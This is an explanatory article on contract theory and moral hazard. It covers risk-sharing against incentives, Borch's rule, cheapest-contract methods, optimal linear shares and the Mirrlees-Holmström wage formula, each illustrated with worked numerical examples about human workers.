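# Insurance versus incentives for a risk-averse agent: how to design the wage, and when to cap it or withhold it

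## The contracting problem and its two extremes

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the agent, does a job for another, the principal, who cannot see how hard the agent works. The principal sees only the result, which depends partly on luck. Economists study what wage the principal should offer as part of contract theory, the branch of economics that covers how people with different interests write agreements. The agent's action affects the result, but the parties cannot write that action into the contract. Economists call this problem moral hazard, a term borrowed from insurance.

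Pay then serves two purposes, which Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, describe as allocating risk and rewarding productive work. These purposes conflict when the agent is risk averse, meaning she prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average. A wage that rises with the result gives her a reason to work, but it also makes her income depend on luck, and the principal could usually carry that risk more cheaply. Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, find the same structure in relationships between clients and lawyers, landlords and tenants, and insurers and the people they insure.

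### One job, and the order of moves

Suppose the owner of a workshop hires a mechanic to look after a machine for a month. The machine's output is worth $6,000 if it runs all month and $2,500 if it breaks down. The mechanic can work carefully, in which case the machine runs all month with probability 0.8, or hastily, in which case the probability is only 0.4. A breakdown doesn't prove that the mechanic was hasty, because the machine also breaks down in one careful month in five.

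The owner first offers a wage for each possible result, and the mechanic accepts or walks away. If she accepts, she chooses her effort, then luck determines whether the machine survives. Both of them see the result, and the owner pays the wage the contract sets for it. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) also assumes that both sides know the odds and each other's preferences when they sign. An owner who did not know how skilled the mechanic was would face a different problem, which economists call adverse selection.

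The result is x, the agent's effort is a, the wage after result x is w(x), and the agent's cost of effort, in units of utility, is c(a). The principal keeps x − w(x), and the agent's utility is u(w(x)) − c(a). Effort affects the probabilities of the results. The chance of result x under effort a is p(x|a), or the density f(x|a) when results vary continuously. Holmström credits the British economist James Mirrlees with this view, in which an agent who picks an effort level is picking a probability distribution over results. It is more useful than writing the result as effort plus noise.

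### What risk costs the agent

The agent dislikes risk because her utility function u is concave, so each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. For example, let u(w) = √w and let the wage be $900 or $2,500 with equal probability. The average wage is $1,700. The two utilities are 30 and 50, which average 40, and a certain $1,600 also gives a utility of 40. The certainty equivalent of the risky wage, the sure sum the agent finds equally good, is therefore $1,600. The remaining $100 is the risk premium, the extra expected pay she needs to accept the risky wage instead of the sure sum. The principal pays this premium on average, but the agent is no better off than with a certain $1,600.

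For small gambles, the premium is close to ½·r·Var(w), where Var(w) is the variance of the wage and r = −u″/u′ measures risk aversion. Here the formula gives $94. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper to that year's economics prize, uses this formula for the agent's cost of bearing risk. It is convenient but can be very inaccurate for large gambles.

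### The two constraints

The owner cannot offer just anything. The participation constraint requires that the contract give the agent at least the utility Ū that she could get elsewhere:

E[u(w(x)) | a] − c(a) ≥ Ū

Here E[ · | a] is the average over results when effort is a. The incentive constraint requires that the effort the principal intends be the agent's own best choice:

E[u(w(x)) | a] − c(a) ≥ E[u(w(x)) | a′] − c(a′), for every other effort a′

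The principal looks for the wage schedule and the effort level that maximise E[x − w(x) | a] subject to both.

Let the mechanic's alternative be a job that pays $1,600 and asks for no special care, so Ū = 40, and let careful work cost her 10 units of utility and hasty work nothing. Consider a contract that pays $3,025 if the machine runs and $900 if it breaks down. The utilities of these wages are 55 and 30. Careful work gives her 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 30 − 10 = 40. Hasty work gives 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 30 = 40. She is just willing to sign and just willing to be careful. (Harris and Raviv adopt the usual convention that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. A few extra dollars for a good month would settle it anyway.)

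The participation constraint is also why the principal cares about the agent's comfort. If the job becomes riskier or more tiring, the agent demands a higher wage, so the principal ends up paying for her risk and effort. Holmström concludes that, in the model, both parties share an interest in finding the best contract, though he adds that this need not be true in practice.

### A flat wage, or the whole result

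At one extreme, the owner pays the same wage whatever happens. The mechanic then carries no risk, but she has no reason to take care, because care lowers her utility by 10 units and doesn't raise her pay. An owner who understands this pays $1,600, expects hasty work, and earns $3,900 − $1,600 = $2,300 on average. Paying a flat $2,500 in the hope of careful work would cost him another $900 without changing how she works.

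At the other extreme he sells her the whole result for a fixed fee. She pays k, keeps x − k, and takes the full gain or loss from her own effort. The highest fee she will accept for this machine is $2,400, which leaves her with $3,600 in a good month and $100 in a bad one. She works carefully, and by a wide margin: careful work gives her a utility of 40 and hasty work 30. But her average income of $2,900 is worth only a certain $2,500 to her. The risk premium is $400, and it comes out of the fee the owner can charge. (The variance formula would have put it at about $169. This is not a small gamble.)

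### The first best and Borch's rule

Economists judge both arrangements against the first best, the best contract available when the principal can observe effort and write it into the agreement. The incentive constraint then drops out and only the participation constraint remains. To see who should carry the risk, let the principal have a utility function V of his own, which may or may not be concave. For a given effort, the problem is to choose the wage at each result so as to maximise V(x − w) + λu(w), where λ is the weight that makes the agent just willing to sign. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

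V′(x − w(x)) / u′(w(x)) = λ, for every result x

This condition is Borch's rule. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, studied insurers who trade risks among themselves, and economists later applied the condition to employment. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, stresses that the ratio must be the same at every result, not just on average.

If the principal is risk neutral, he cares only about average profit and V′ is a constant. The rule then requires u′(w(x)) to be constant too, which for a risk-averse agent means a constant wage. For example, under the contract that pays $3,025 in a good month and $900 after a breakdown, an extra dollar adds 1/110 of a unit of utility in a good month but 1/60 after a breakdown. Cutting the good-month wage by 25 cents and raising the breakdown wage by a dollar makes the mechanic better off, and average pay does not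 change because good months are four times as common. A similar swap is available whenever the two wages differ.

When both sides dislike risk, they share it. Differentiating Borch's rule gives w′(x) = R_P / (R_P + R_A), where R_P and R_A are the risk aversion of the principal and the agent, each measured as r was above. If the owner is half as risk averse as the mechanic, the mechanic's pay changes by a third of any change in the result. The usual, simpler assumption is that the principal is risk neutral, which fits a large company better than a man with one machine. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences defends this assumption on the ground that the principal is often richer or better diversified.

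The mechanic's first-best wage is a flat $2,500, since √2,500 − 10 = 40. The owner then earns $5,300 − $2,500 = $2,800 from careful work, compared with $2,300 from hasty work, so he prefers careful work. When the owner cannot observe effort, his best option is the contract that pays $3,025 or $900, which is called the second best.

| Arrangement | Pay if machine runs | Pay if it breaks down | Effort | Mechanic's average pay | Owner's average profit |
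|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage, effort hidden | $1,600 | $1,600 | hasty | $1,600 | $2,300 |
| Sale for $2,400 | $3,600 | $100 | careful | $2,900 | $2,400 |
| Second best | $3,025 | $900 | careful | $2,600 | $2,700 |
| First best | $2,500 | $2,500 | careful | $2,500 | $2,800 |

The mechanic's utility is 40 in every row, so the whole difference falls on the owner.

The second best is strictly worse than the first best, as in the last two rows, when the agent is risk averse, effort is costly to her and more effort shifts the odds smoothly towards better results. Holmström proved this in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). His example also uses a machine repairman, whose effort sets the average time until the machine fails. With a fixed weight on the repairman's utility, the best contract calls for half as much effort when effort is hidden as when it is observed.

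The second best also requires the principal to commit not to renegotiate, which Stole lists among the conditions of the result. Once the mechanic has done the month's work, but before anyone knows whether the machine will last, the risk in her wage no longer serves any purpose. She would accept a certain $2,500 in place of a wage that costs the owner $2,600 on average, so both would gain from switching to a fixed wage between those amounts. If she expects that to happen, she has no reason to be careful when she does the work.

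### When the conflict disappears

If the owner can observe effort, he can offer $2,500 for careful work and nothing otherwise, which Holmström's 1979 paper calls a forcing contract. But the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that the parties must also be able to describe the right action in advance, and a court must be able to verify it. For example, a foreman may know who is slacking but be unable to prove it.

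Observing luck works as well as observing effort. If the owner could tell when a breakdown came from a cracked part that no care would have saved, he could work out the agent's effort from the result. Harris and Raviv prove that when a contract already depends on both the result and the state of luck, making it depend on effort too brings no gain.

The conflict also vanishes if the agent is risk neutral, because selling her the job then requires no risk premium. She chooses effort to maximise E[x | a] − k − c(a), with c(a) now in dollars. The fee k is constant and does not affect her choice, so she picks the effort that maximises the total gain. Harris and Raviv argue that no other contract can improve on this. Whatever the existing contract, the principal can instead sell the job for the average amount that contract earns, and so get the same sum for certain. The agent can repeat her old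 effort for the same average pay, or choose an effort she prefers. So neither side loses, and nobody needs to monitor anything.

The sale works only if the agent can bear the losses. Suppose the mechanic is risk neutral and counts the trouble of careful work as $900. The owner can charge her $2,800, his full first-best profit, and she will work carefully. In a good month she has $3,200 left, but in a bad month she must pay $300 of her own money. If she has no savings, or if the law gives her limited liability, meaning that nobody can make her pay, the sale is impossible even though she is risk neutral.

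Holmström's lecture adds the case in which some results are impossible under the intended effort. If careful work guaranteed at least twenty days of running and hasty work did not, a breakdown on day twelve would prove that the mechanic had been hasty. The owner could impose a heavy penalty for such a breakdown and pay a flat wage otherwise. A careful mechanic would never face the penalty, but real evidence is rarely this conclusive.

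### Where the theory came from

Insurers knew about moral hazard long before Kenneth Arrow brought the term into economics in 1963, when he was asking why people could not insure themselves against more of life's risks. In 1970 Zeckhauser's *Medical Insurance* put numbers on the trade-off between insurance and incentives. In his example, patients stay healthy with probability 0.94, get appendicitis with probability 0.05 and get cancer with probability 0.01. If the insurer sees only the bill, the best simple proportional plan has patients pay about 3.4% of it, and a cancer patient spends about $23,700 on treatment. If the insurer could tell the illnesses apart, it would pay a lump sum for each, and the same patient would spend $21,502. Zeckhauser called the best available plan "a happy compromise".

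Spence and Zeckhauser (1971), in *Insurance, Information, and Individual Action*, distinguished cases by what the insurer can monitor. An insurer who sees both the customer's action and the outcome can spread risk completely, but one who sees only the outcome has to offer less protection to keep the customer careful.

The terms principal and agent came into common use two years later with Ross's *The Economic Theory of Agency*. In his model, the agent does not mind the work itself, so the two sides can disagree only about which risks are worth taking. Ross showed that for some preferences a linear fee removes this disagreement. Barry Mitnick presented a theory of agency for institutions to political scientists the same year, and he recalls in *Papers on the Theory of Agency* that he and Ross reached the idea independently.

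Mirrlees introduced the agent who dislikes effort, which gave the problem its modern form. He wrote *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees, 1999) in 1975, and it circulated for more than two decades before a journal printed it. In it he gave conditions under which pay based on results alone comes arbitrarily close to the first best, and he warned that a common mathematical shortcut for solving such problems can fail. Holmström (1979) and Shavell (1979), the latter in *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship*, worked out how the best contract should use whatever the principal can observe. Holmström's paper contains the formula that ties the wage for each result to how strongly that result indicates effort.

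## What an incentive costs, and how strong to make it

In the workshop, hidden effort costs the owner $100 a month, because he pays the mechanic $2,600 on average instead of $2,500. Before he agrees to pay more, he needs to know whether a cheaper contract would also induce careful work, and whether careful work is worth the cost. Hart and Grossman (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, answer these questions separately. For each effort level, the principal finds the cheapest contract that induces it. He then subtracts the contract's cost from the value of the output that effort brings, and picks the effort level that leaves him the most.

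### The cheapest contract for a given effort

Suppose a day's job has the same odds as the mechanic's month. The result is good with probability 0.8 if the worker makes an effort and 0.4 if she doesn't. A wage of w dollars gives her a utility of √w, effort lowers her utility by 2, and she can get a utility of 10 elsewhere. A principal who wants no effort pays her $100. A principal who wants effort and can observe it pays a flat $144, because √144 − 2 = 10.

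When he can't see her effort, the wage has to give her a reason to make it. Let v₁ be the utility of her wage after a good result and v₀ the utility of her wage after a bad one. Effort raises the chance of a good result by 0.4, so it raises her expected utility from the wage by 0.4(v₁ − v₀). This gain must be at least the 2 units of utility she loses by making the effort, so v₁ − v₀ must be at least 5. She must also be willing to sign, which requires 0.8v₁ + 0.2v₀ − 2 ≥ 10.

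The cheapest contract meets both conditions exactly. If it left her better off than she would be elsewhere, the principal could lower both utilities by the same amount without changing the gap between them. If the gap were wider than 5, he could narrow it and expose her to less risk. So v₁ = 13 and v₀ = 8, which means wages of $169 and $64. Her expected pay is 0.8 × 169 + 0.2 × 64 = $148, which is $4 more than the $144 he would pay if he could observe effort. The extra $4 compensates her for bearing the risk.

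With this utility function, a wage is the square of the utility it gives, so expected pay equals the square of the average utility plus the variance of utility. Here that is 12² + 0.8 × 0.2 × 5² = 144 + 4. If p is the probability of a good result with effort, q the probability without it, and c the cost of effort, the general formula is

price of the risk = p(1 − p) · [c / (p − q)]²

(The formula holds as long as v₀ isn't negative, since no wage gives a negative utility here.) The mechanic's $100 comes from the same formula: her effort cost is 10 units, so the gap is 25, and 0.16 × 25² = 100. The price rises with the square of the effort cost, and it also rises quickly when effort makes less difference to the result. If the worker had a 0.6 chance of a good result without effort, the gap would have to be 10, the wages would be $196 and $16, and the risk would cost the principal $16 instead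 of $4.

Hart and Grossman's method depends on choosing utilities instead of wages. The main difficulty in the general problem, as Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2016) explain in *Moral Hazard*, is that the incentive constraint is itself a maximisation problem. If the agent has a finite number of options, the constraint becomes a list of inequalities, one for each effort the principal wants to deter. These inequalities are nonlinear in wages but linear in utilities, and the cost of providing utility is convex, meaning that each further unit costs more than the last. The principal is therefore minimising a convex cost under linear constraints, so a contract that no small change can improve is the cheapest contract overall. The common shortcut of deterring only small deviations from the intended effort does not guarantee this.

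The method requires that the agent's ranking of risky incomes not depend on how hard she works. Utility of the form u(w) − c(a) meets this requirement, as does a more general form that Stole sets out, in which effort can also scale the utility of money up or down. With u(w) − c(a), the principal never has a reason to pay the agent more than she needs to sign the contract, but with the more general form he may choose to, because a better-off agent can be cheaper to motivate.

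### Whether the effort is worth its price

Let C(a) be the expected pay under the cheapest contract that induces effort a, and let B(a) be the expected output from that effort. The principal chooses a to maximise B(a) − C(a).

In the day's job, C is $100 without effort and $148 with it, so the principal will induce effort only if it adds more than $48 to expected output. If he could observe effort, it would cost him only $44 more, so effort is efficient if it adds more than $44. If it adds $46, he pays a flat $100 and gets no effort, although both sides could gain from effort if he could observe it.

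The value of the output matters only when the principal chooses how much effort to ask for. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo point out that the best wage schedule for a given effort doesn't depend on what the result is worth to the principal. Suppose a good result is worth $200 more than a bad one to one employer and $2,000 more to another. If both want effort from the same worker at the same odds, both should pay her $169 for a good result and $64 for a bad one. The employer with more at stake is more likely to want the effort.

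The separation becomes more useful when the worker has more than two options. Suppose she can also make a moderate effort, which costs her 0.8 units and gives a good result with probability 0.6.

| Effort | Chance of a good result | Wage after a good result | Wage after a bad result | Expected pay | Pay if effort were observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | $100.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 |
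| Moderate | 0.6 | $153.76 | $70.56 | $120.48 | $116.64 |
| Full | 0.8 | $174.24 | $51.84 | $149.76 | $144.00 |

Full effort now costs the principal $149.76 instead of $148, although its chance of success and its burden on the worker haven't changed. Under the old wages of $169 and $64, the worker would choose moderate effort, which gives her a utility of 8 + 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 10.2. To prevent this, the principal has to widen the gap in utility between the two wages from 5 to 6. Moderate effort, rather than idleness, is now the alternative that determines how large the gap must be.

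Suppose a good result is worth V dollars more than a bad one. A principal who can't see effort asks for none if V is below $102.40, moderate effort if V is between $102.40 and $146.40, and full effort above that. If he could see effort, the cutoffs would be $83.20 and $136.80. Hidden effort therefore lowers the effort he asks for only when V is between $83.20 and $102.40 or between $136.80 and $146.40. At other values he asks for the same effort as he would if he could see it, but if that effort is moderate or full, he must still pay the agent extra for bearing risk.

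Some effort levels cannot be induced by any contract. If moderate effort cost the worker 1.2 units, he would choose it over idleness only if the gap were at least 6, and over full effort only if the gap were no more than 4, so no contract would work. Hart and Grossman's method treats the cost of inducing such an effort as infinite. Stole gives the simplest case, an action that is more tiring than another but leads to the same odds.

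Wang (2013), in *A Note on Moral Hazard and Linear Compensation Schemes*, calls the method elegant but not easy to apply in practice. It handles cases like these cleanly, but when effort and results vary continuously, the principal would have to solve a separate problem for every possible level of effort, each with infinitely many deviations to deter. Most applied work therefore uses a simpler model whose solution is a formula.

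### The best share of output

With two results, a single number, the gap in utility, fixes the strength of incentives. With many results, the principal has to choose a wage for each. He gets back to a single number if he considers only straight lines:

w(x) = F + b·x

Here F is fixed pay and b is the agent's share of output. A commission of 30% means b = 0.3.

The simpler model also removes the effect of the agent's wealth, which is large in the day's job. Effort there costs $44 when observed, but if the worker could get a utility of 20 elsewhere, the same effort would cost 22² − 20² = $84, because an extra dollar would add less to her utility. The simpler model gives the agent constant absolute risk aversion, with utility −exp(−r(w − c(a))). Her dislike of a given gamble, measured by r, then stays the same however rich she is, and her effort cost is an amount of money. Rasmusen's *Moral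 Hazard* (2005) works through examples with observed effort in which the wage drops out of the condition for the best effort once effort has a money cost.

Let output be x = a + ε, where the noise ε is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ², and let effort cost ka²/2. The wage then has mean F + ba and variance b²σ². With this utility function and normal noise, the approximate risk premium ½·r·Var(w) becomes exact. The agent's certainty equivalent, after her effort cost, is

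F + ba − ka²/2 − ½rb²σ²

She chooses effort a to maximize this. An extra unit of effort earns her b and costs her ka, so she works until b = ka. Fixed pay doesn't affect her choice.

Hart and Grossman's two steps now take a few lines. To get effort a from a linear contract, the principal has to offer the share b = ka. If the agent could earn a certain w₀ elsewhere, her expected pay must be

C(a) = w₀ + ka²/2 + ½r(ka)²σ²

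which covers her alternative, her effort and her risk. Expected output is a, so the principal gains 1 from each extra unit of effort, and he should ask for more until

1 = ka + rk²σ²a = ka(1 + rkσ²)

Since b = ka, the best share is

b = 1 / (1 + rkσ²)

If the principal could see effort, he would ask for more until 1 = ka. So hidden effort multiplies his marginal cost of effort by 1 + rkσ². Georgiadis derives the same share in *Module 4*, a set of lecture notes on linear contracts, by substituting the agent's choice of effort into the principal's profit.

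The share is smaller when the agent is more risk averse or when output is noisier. It is also smaller when k is large. Holmström explains that the agent's effort rises by 1/k when her share rises by one unit, so when k is large, raising her share adds risk but little effort. The prediction about noise has found only mixed support in data on actual pay.

If r = 2, k = 1 and σ² = 0.5, then rkσ² = 1 and the best share is 0.5. The surplus in the table below is output minus the cost of effort and the risk premium. In the first best, effort is 1 and the surplus is 0.5 at either level of noise.

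| Noise (σ²) | Agent's share | Effort | Risk premium | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | **0.5 (best)** | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | **0.333 (best)** | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

At the lower noise level, the best contract loses 0.25, which is half of the first-best surplus. The risk premium accounts for 0.125 of the loss, and the agent's lower effort accounts for the other 0.125. Selling her the whole output would restore first-best effort, but the risk premium would then cancel out the entire surplus.

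Doubling the noise cuts the best share to a third and the surplus to 0.167. The risk premium falls a little, from 0.125 to 0.111, because the principal responds by passing less of the noise on to the agent. The observed risk premium is therefore a poor guide to how serious an incentive problem is. In a very noisy job, the agent may carry hardly any risk, and nearly all of the loss comes from effort the agent doesn't make because the incentive is weak.

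At the best share b, the surplus is b/(2k), while the first-best surplus is 1/(2k). The best share therefore equals the fraction of the first-best surplus that the two parties can realise. If the best commission is 20%, they lose 80% of the potential gain because effort is hidden.

Nobody knows an agent's r precisely, but a small error in the share reduces the surplus only slightly. At the lower noise level, setting the share at 0.4 or 0.6 instead of 0.5 reduces the surplus by 0.01, or 4%. The loss grows with the square of the error, so larger errors do much more damage.

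Fixed pay only divides the surplus. If the agent's outside income is zero, F is zero at the lower noise level, because her half of the output exactly compensates her for her effort and risk. At the higher noise level, F is about 0.056. With the same outside income, F is negative when rkσ² is below 1, so she pays for the job, as in the sale of the machine. Georgiadis's derivation also allows negative salaries. A better outside offer raises F by the same amount and doesn't change b. If the agent can't pay, the principal may have to leave her more than her outside income, and the formula no longer gives his best share.

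### The same trade-off in procurement

Governments that buy ships or buildings face the same choice, except that the contractor's effort lowers a cost instead of raising an output. A cost-plus contract, in which the buyer reimburses the project's cost and adds a fee, works like the flat wage. A fixed-price contract works like the sale of the machine, because the contractor keeps every dollar saved and pays for every overrun. Incentive contracts fall between these extremes and use a sharing ratio to divide each extra dollar of cost between the buyer and the contractor.

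Martin Weitzman analysed that ratio in *Efficient Incentive Contracts* (1980), several years before the linear model took its standard form. He related the best ratio to the uncertainty of the cost and to the contractor's risk aversion and ability to keep costs down, which correspond to σ², r and 1/k.

With the assumptions used above, the contractor's best share of a cost overrun is again 1/(1 + rkσ²). If money is measured in millions of dollars and r = k = 0.5, the contractor would save $2 million in the first best through effort that costs $1 million, a net gain of $1 million. On a routine building, where costs typically differ from the estimate by $1 million (σ = 1), the contractor should bear 80% of any overrun, and saves $1.6 million. On an untried design, where they differ by $4 million (σ = 4), the share falls to 20% and the saving to $0.4 million. The contract for the routine building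 should be close to fixed-price and the one for the untried design close to cost-plus, even if the same contractor does both.

### When a straight line is really the best contract

The formula gives the best *linear* contract, but a nonlinear contract can do better in the model as described, with one effort, one normally distributed result and one payment. By Mirrlees's result, a flat wage with a severe enough penalty for extremely bad results would recover almost all of the 0.25 lost in the numerical example.

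No best contract exists in that case, because every penalty scheme can be slightly improved. Among the conditions that guarantee a best contract, Hart and Holmstrom's *The theory of contracts* singles out Grossman and Hart's requirement that the probabilities the agent controls stay above some minimum. The tails of a normal distribution violate this requirement. For a one-shot job with normal noise, a linear contract is therefore an assumption that economists make because it gives simple answers.

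Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, found a setting in which linear pay is optimal among all contracts. Holmström recalls that Mirrlees's example pushed them to look for one. He thought the example's strange result arose because the agent chooses only a single number, her effort, while the principal can fine-tune an entire pay schedule against her, so he and Milgrom gave the agent more to choose.

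In their model, the agent acts many times before she is paid. For example, a salesperson makes one sale or none each day, sees the result, and then decides how hard to work the next day. The principal pays her at the end of the month and can base her pay on the whole record of sales. She has constant absolute risk aversion, her effort has a money cost, and every day offers the same opportunities.

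Suppose that she has already earned y, net of effort, and will earn a further z. Her utility is

−exp(−r(y + z)) = exp(−ry) · [−exp(−rz)]

The factor exp(−ry) is positive and she can no longer change it, so it doesn't affect how she ranks her options for the rest of the month. A good first week therefore doesn't make her lazier or bolder. The principal faces the same problem every morning, so the same daily contract is best every day. Her pay for the month is then a fixed amount plus the same bonus for every sale, whenever she makes it. With a different utility function, a successful first week would change her attitude to risk, and the best bonus for the second week would generally change too.

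Pay in this result is linear in the number of times each outcome occurs, but not necessarily in total profit. Hellwig and Schmidt (2001) draw attention to the difference in *Discrete-Time Approximations of the Holmström-Milgrom Brownian-Motion Model of Intertemporal Incentive Provision*. Suppose that a day's profit can be 0, 1 or 2, and that the best daily payments for these outcomes are 0, 5 and 6. Two days with a profit of 1 earn the agent 10, while a day of 0 and a day of 2 earn her 6, even though total profit is 2 in both cases. When each day has only two possible outcomes, as with the salesperson, pay is also linear in total profit.

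Holmstrom and Milgrom get pay that is linear in profit itself by letting the agent act continuously. Cumulative profit then follows a Brownian motion, a path that many tiny, independent shocks push up and down. Effort sets the path's average speed but not its variability. If the principal observes only cumulative profit, and not the separate kinds of events behind it, the best contract is linear in final profit, and the agent works at a constant rate throughout. Final profit is then normally distributed around her effort, as in the one-shot model, but here the linear contract with share 1/(1 + rkσ²) is optimal among all contracts, not only linear ones.

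Hellwig and Schmidt prove that a contract linear in profit is also close to optimal when time is divided into short periods, if the principal sees only the final total and the agent can destroy some of the profit unnoticed. If the principal can follow total profit from one period to the next, he can work out each period's result by subtraction, and pay is again linear only in the counts.

Economists often justify linear pay more intuitively, by arguing that agents can game any other scheme. If a salesperson gets a bonus for reaching a monthly target, she can stop working once she reaches it, or delay sales until the next month if she expects to miss it. A constant commission pays her the same for the next sale, whatever she has sold so far. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute their result partly to the agent's many ways of exploiting complicated contracts. Hellwig and Schmidt object that manipulation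 plays no part in most of the formal analysis, in which the principal observes everything that happens except effort. They seem to be right about the proofs, which rely mostly on constant risk aversion and unchanging opportunities. Gaming is still a good practical reason to avoid targets, but that argument is separate from the formal one.

Trade between agents is another reason to use a linear contract. Stole notes that if many sharecroppers can pass output to one another, only a linear contract keeps them from gaining by it. Suppose a landlord pays a bonus for harvests of at least 10 sacks, and two neighbours have 9 and 12. The neighbour with 12 can give one sack to the other, so that both collect the bonus, and they split the gain.

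Edmans and Gabaix later obtained similarly simple contracts without assuming exponential utility, normal noise or continuous time, as Holmstrom and Milgrom do. In their model, the agent acts after seeing each period's noise. When effort has a money cost, they find that pay is linear in output and that, for a given target effort, the slope doesn't depend on the noise or the agent's utility function. In the linear model above, inducing effort a also takes a share of ka, whatever r and σ² are. Risk affects the share there only because it makes the principal ask for less effort.

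The 1987 paper does not justify linear pay for a job with a single action and a single result, though it is often cited for that. Wang objects that the paper's argument is about behaviour over time, and gives a one-shot example in which the best contract is not linear. The noise in the example has a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric like the normal distribution but has a sharp peak and fatter tails. If the principal is risk neutral and the agent has constant absolute risk aversion, the best contract pays one flat wage for any output below the expected level and a higher flat wage for any output above it.

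## How to pay each result

A principal who is not limited to a linear wage has to choose a wage for every possible result. One formula gives all of these wages, based on how much effort changes the chance of each result.

Suppose the day's job can have a poor, fair or good result. The probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 with effort, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 without it. As before, a wage of w dollars gives the worker a utility of √w, effort lowers her utility by 2, and she can get a utility of 10 elsewhere.

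### Deriving the wage formula

Let p(x) be the probability of result x with effort and q(x) the probability without it. Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, derive the formula by choosing utilities instead of wages, as Hart and Grossman did. Let v(x) be the utility of the wage after result x, and let k(v) be the wage that gives utility v, which is v² in the example. The principal minimises expected pay, Σ p(x)k(v(x)), subject to the participation and incentive constraints:

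Σ p(x)v(x) − c ≥ Ū

Σ [p(x) − q(x)]v(x) ≥ c

The Lagrangian puts a price on each constraint, λ on participation and μ on incentives:

L = Σ p(x)k(v(x)) − λ[Σ p(x)v(x) − c − Ū] − μ[Σ (p(x) − q(x))v(x) − c]

Each v(x) appears only in the terms for its own result, so the principal can set the derivative to zero one result at a time:

p(x)k′(v(x)) = λp(x) + μ[p(x) − q(x)]

Here k′(v) is the cost in dollars of giving the agent one more unit of utility. An extra dollar adds u′(w) units, so one unit costs 1/u′(w) dollars. Dividing by p(x) gives

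1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ·[1 − q(x)/p(x)]

The term in square brackets is the score of the result. It is zero if the result is equally likely with and without effort, positive if effort makes the result more likely, and negative if effort makes it less likely. If effort varies continuously and the principal has to deter only small deviations, the same steps give a score of f_a/f, the proportional change in the density of the result when effort rises slightly. Ke and Ryan (2017), in *Monotonicity of optimal contracts without the first-order approach*, call the formula the Mirrlees-Holmström condition.

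To find λ and μ, note that the scores average zero when the agent works, because both sets of probabilities add up to one. Averaging the formula over all results therefore shows that λ is the average cost of giving her one more unit of utility. In the example 1/u′(w) = 2√w, so

√w(x) = λ/2 + (μ/2)·score(x)

Her average utility from the wage must be 12, so λ is 24. Her gain from working is μ/2 times the variance of the score. The variance is 0.675 and the gain must equal her effort cost of 2, so μ is 5.93.

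| Result | Probability with effort | Probability without effort | Score | Utility of the wage | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 7.56 | $57.09 |
| Fair | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 12.00 | $144.00 |
| Good | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 14.22 | $202.27 |

Expected pay is $149.93, which is $5.93 more than the flat $144 the principal would pay if he could observe effort. This extra pay compensates the agent for risk. With this utility function, it equals c²/Var(score) as long as no wage hits zero. In the earlier job with two results, the score had a variance of 1, so the extra pay was $4. It is higher in the three-result job because the results are weaker evidence of effort.

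### Pay follows evidence, not value

The worker gets her first-best wage for a fair result, because a fair result is no evidence of whether she made an effort. A poor result is twice as strong evidence against effort as a good result is for it, so her pay lowers her utility by 4.44 after a poor result and raises it by 2.22 after a good one.

As in the job with two results, these wages don't depend on what the results are worth to the principal. He pays $58 more for a good result than for a fair one even if it brings him only $10 more. (If he is risk averse himself, the left side of the formula becomes V′(x − w)/u′(w), as in Borch's rule, and the value of the result then matters for sharing risk. The incentive term on the right doesn't change.)

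The principal already knows that the agent has worked, because he chose the wages so that she would. Yet the contract pays her as if he were using the result to judge whether she had. Holmström finds this "quite surprising" in his Nobel lecture. It happens because a wage cut after result x deters idleness in proportion to q(x) − p(x), the amount by which idleness raises the chance of x, but an agent who has worked still suffers the cut with probability p(x). Holmström's 1979 paper describes the size of the score as a benefit-cost ratio for departing from full insurance.

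The multiplier μ must be positive. The agent's gain from working, before subtracting the cost of effort, is the covariance between the score and the utility of her wage. If μ were zero, the wage would be flat and she would gain nothing. If μ were negative, results that indicate effort would earn her less, and she would lose by working. Holmstrom's proof for continuous effort shows that a positive μ also means the principal would still like the agent to work harder than she does under the best contract, because he would keep part of what her extra effort produced and she would bear all of its cost.

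### When better results earn more

Because μ is positive, pay always rises with the score, so it rises with the result only if better results have higher scores. This assumption, called the monotone likelihood ratio property, holds for many standard distributions, including the normal and the exponential. It is stronger than assuming that effort makes better results more likely overall.

Stole gives an example in which a better result does not always earn a higher wage. The probabilities of a poor, fair and good result are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 with effort, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 without it. Effort raises both the chance of a result that is at least fair and the chance of a good one. But a poor result is common either way, while a fair one is four times as likely without effort. The scores are therefore −0.25, −3 and 0.8. For the worker in the day's job, the best wages would be $134.52 for a poor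 result, $51.56 for a fair one and $176.49 for a good one.

Holmström describes how such a pattern can arise even when the result is simply effort plus noise. If times are either good or bad, the results cluster around two levels. A result just below the upper cluster is better than anything likely in bad times, but it suggests that times were good and the agent slacked.

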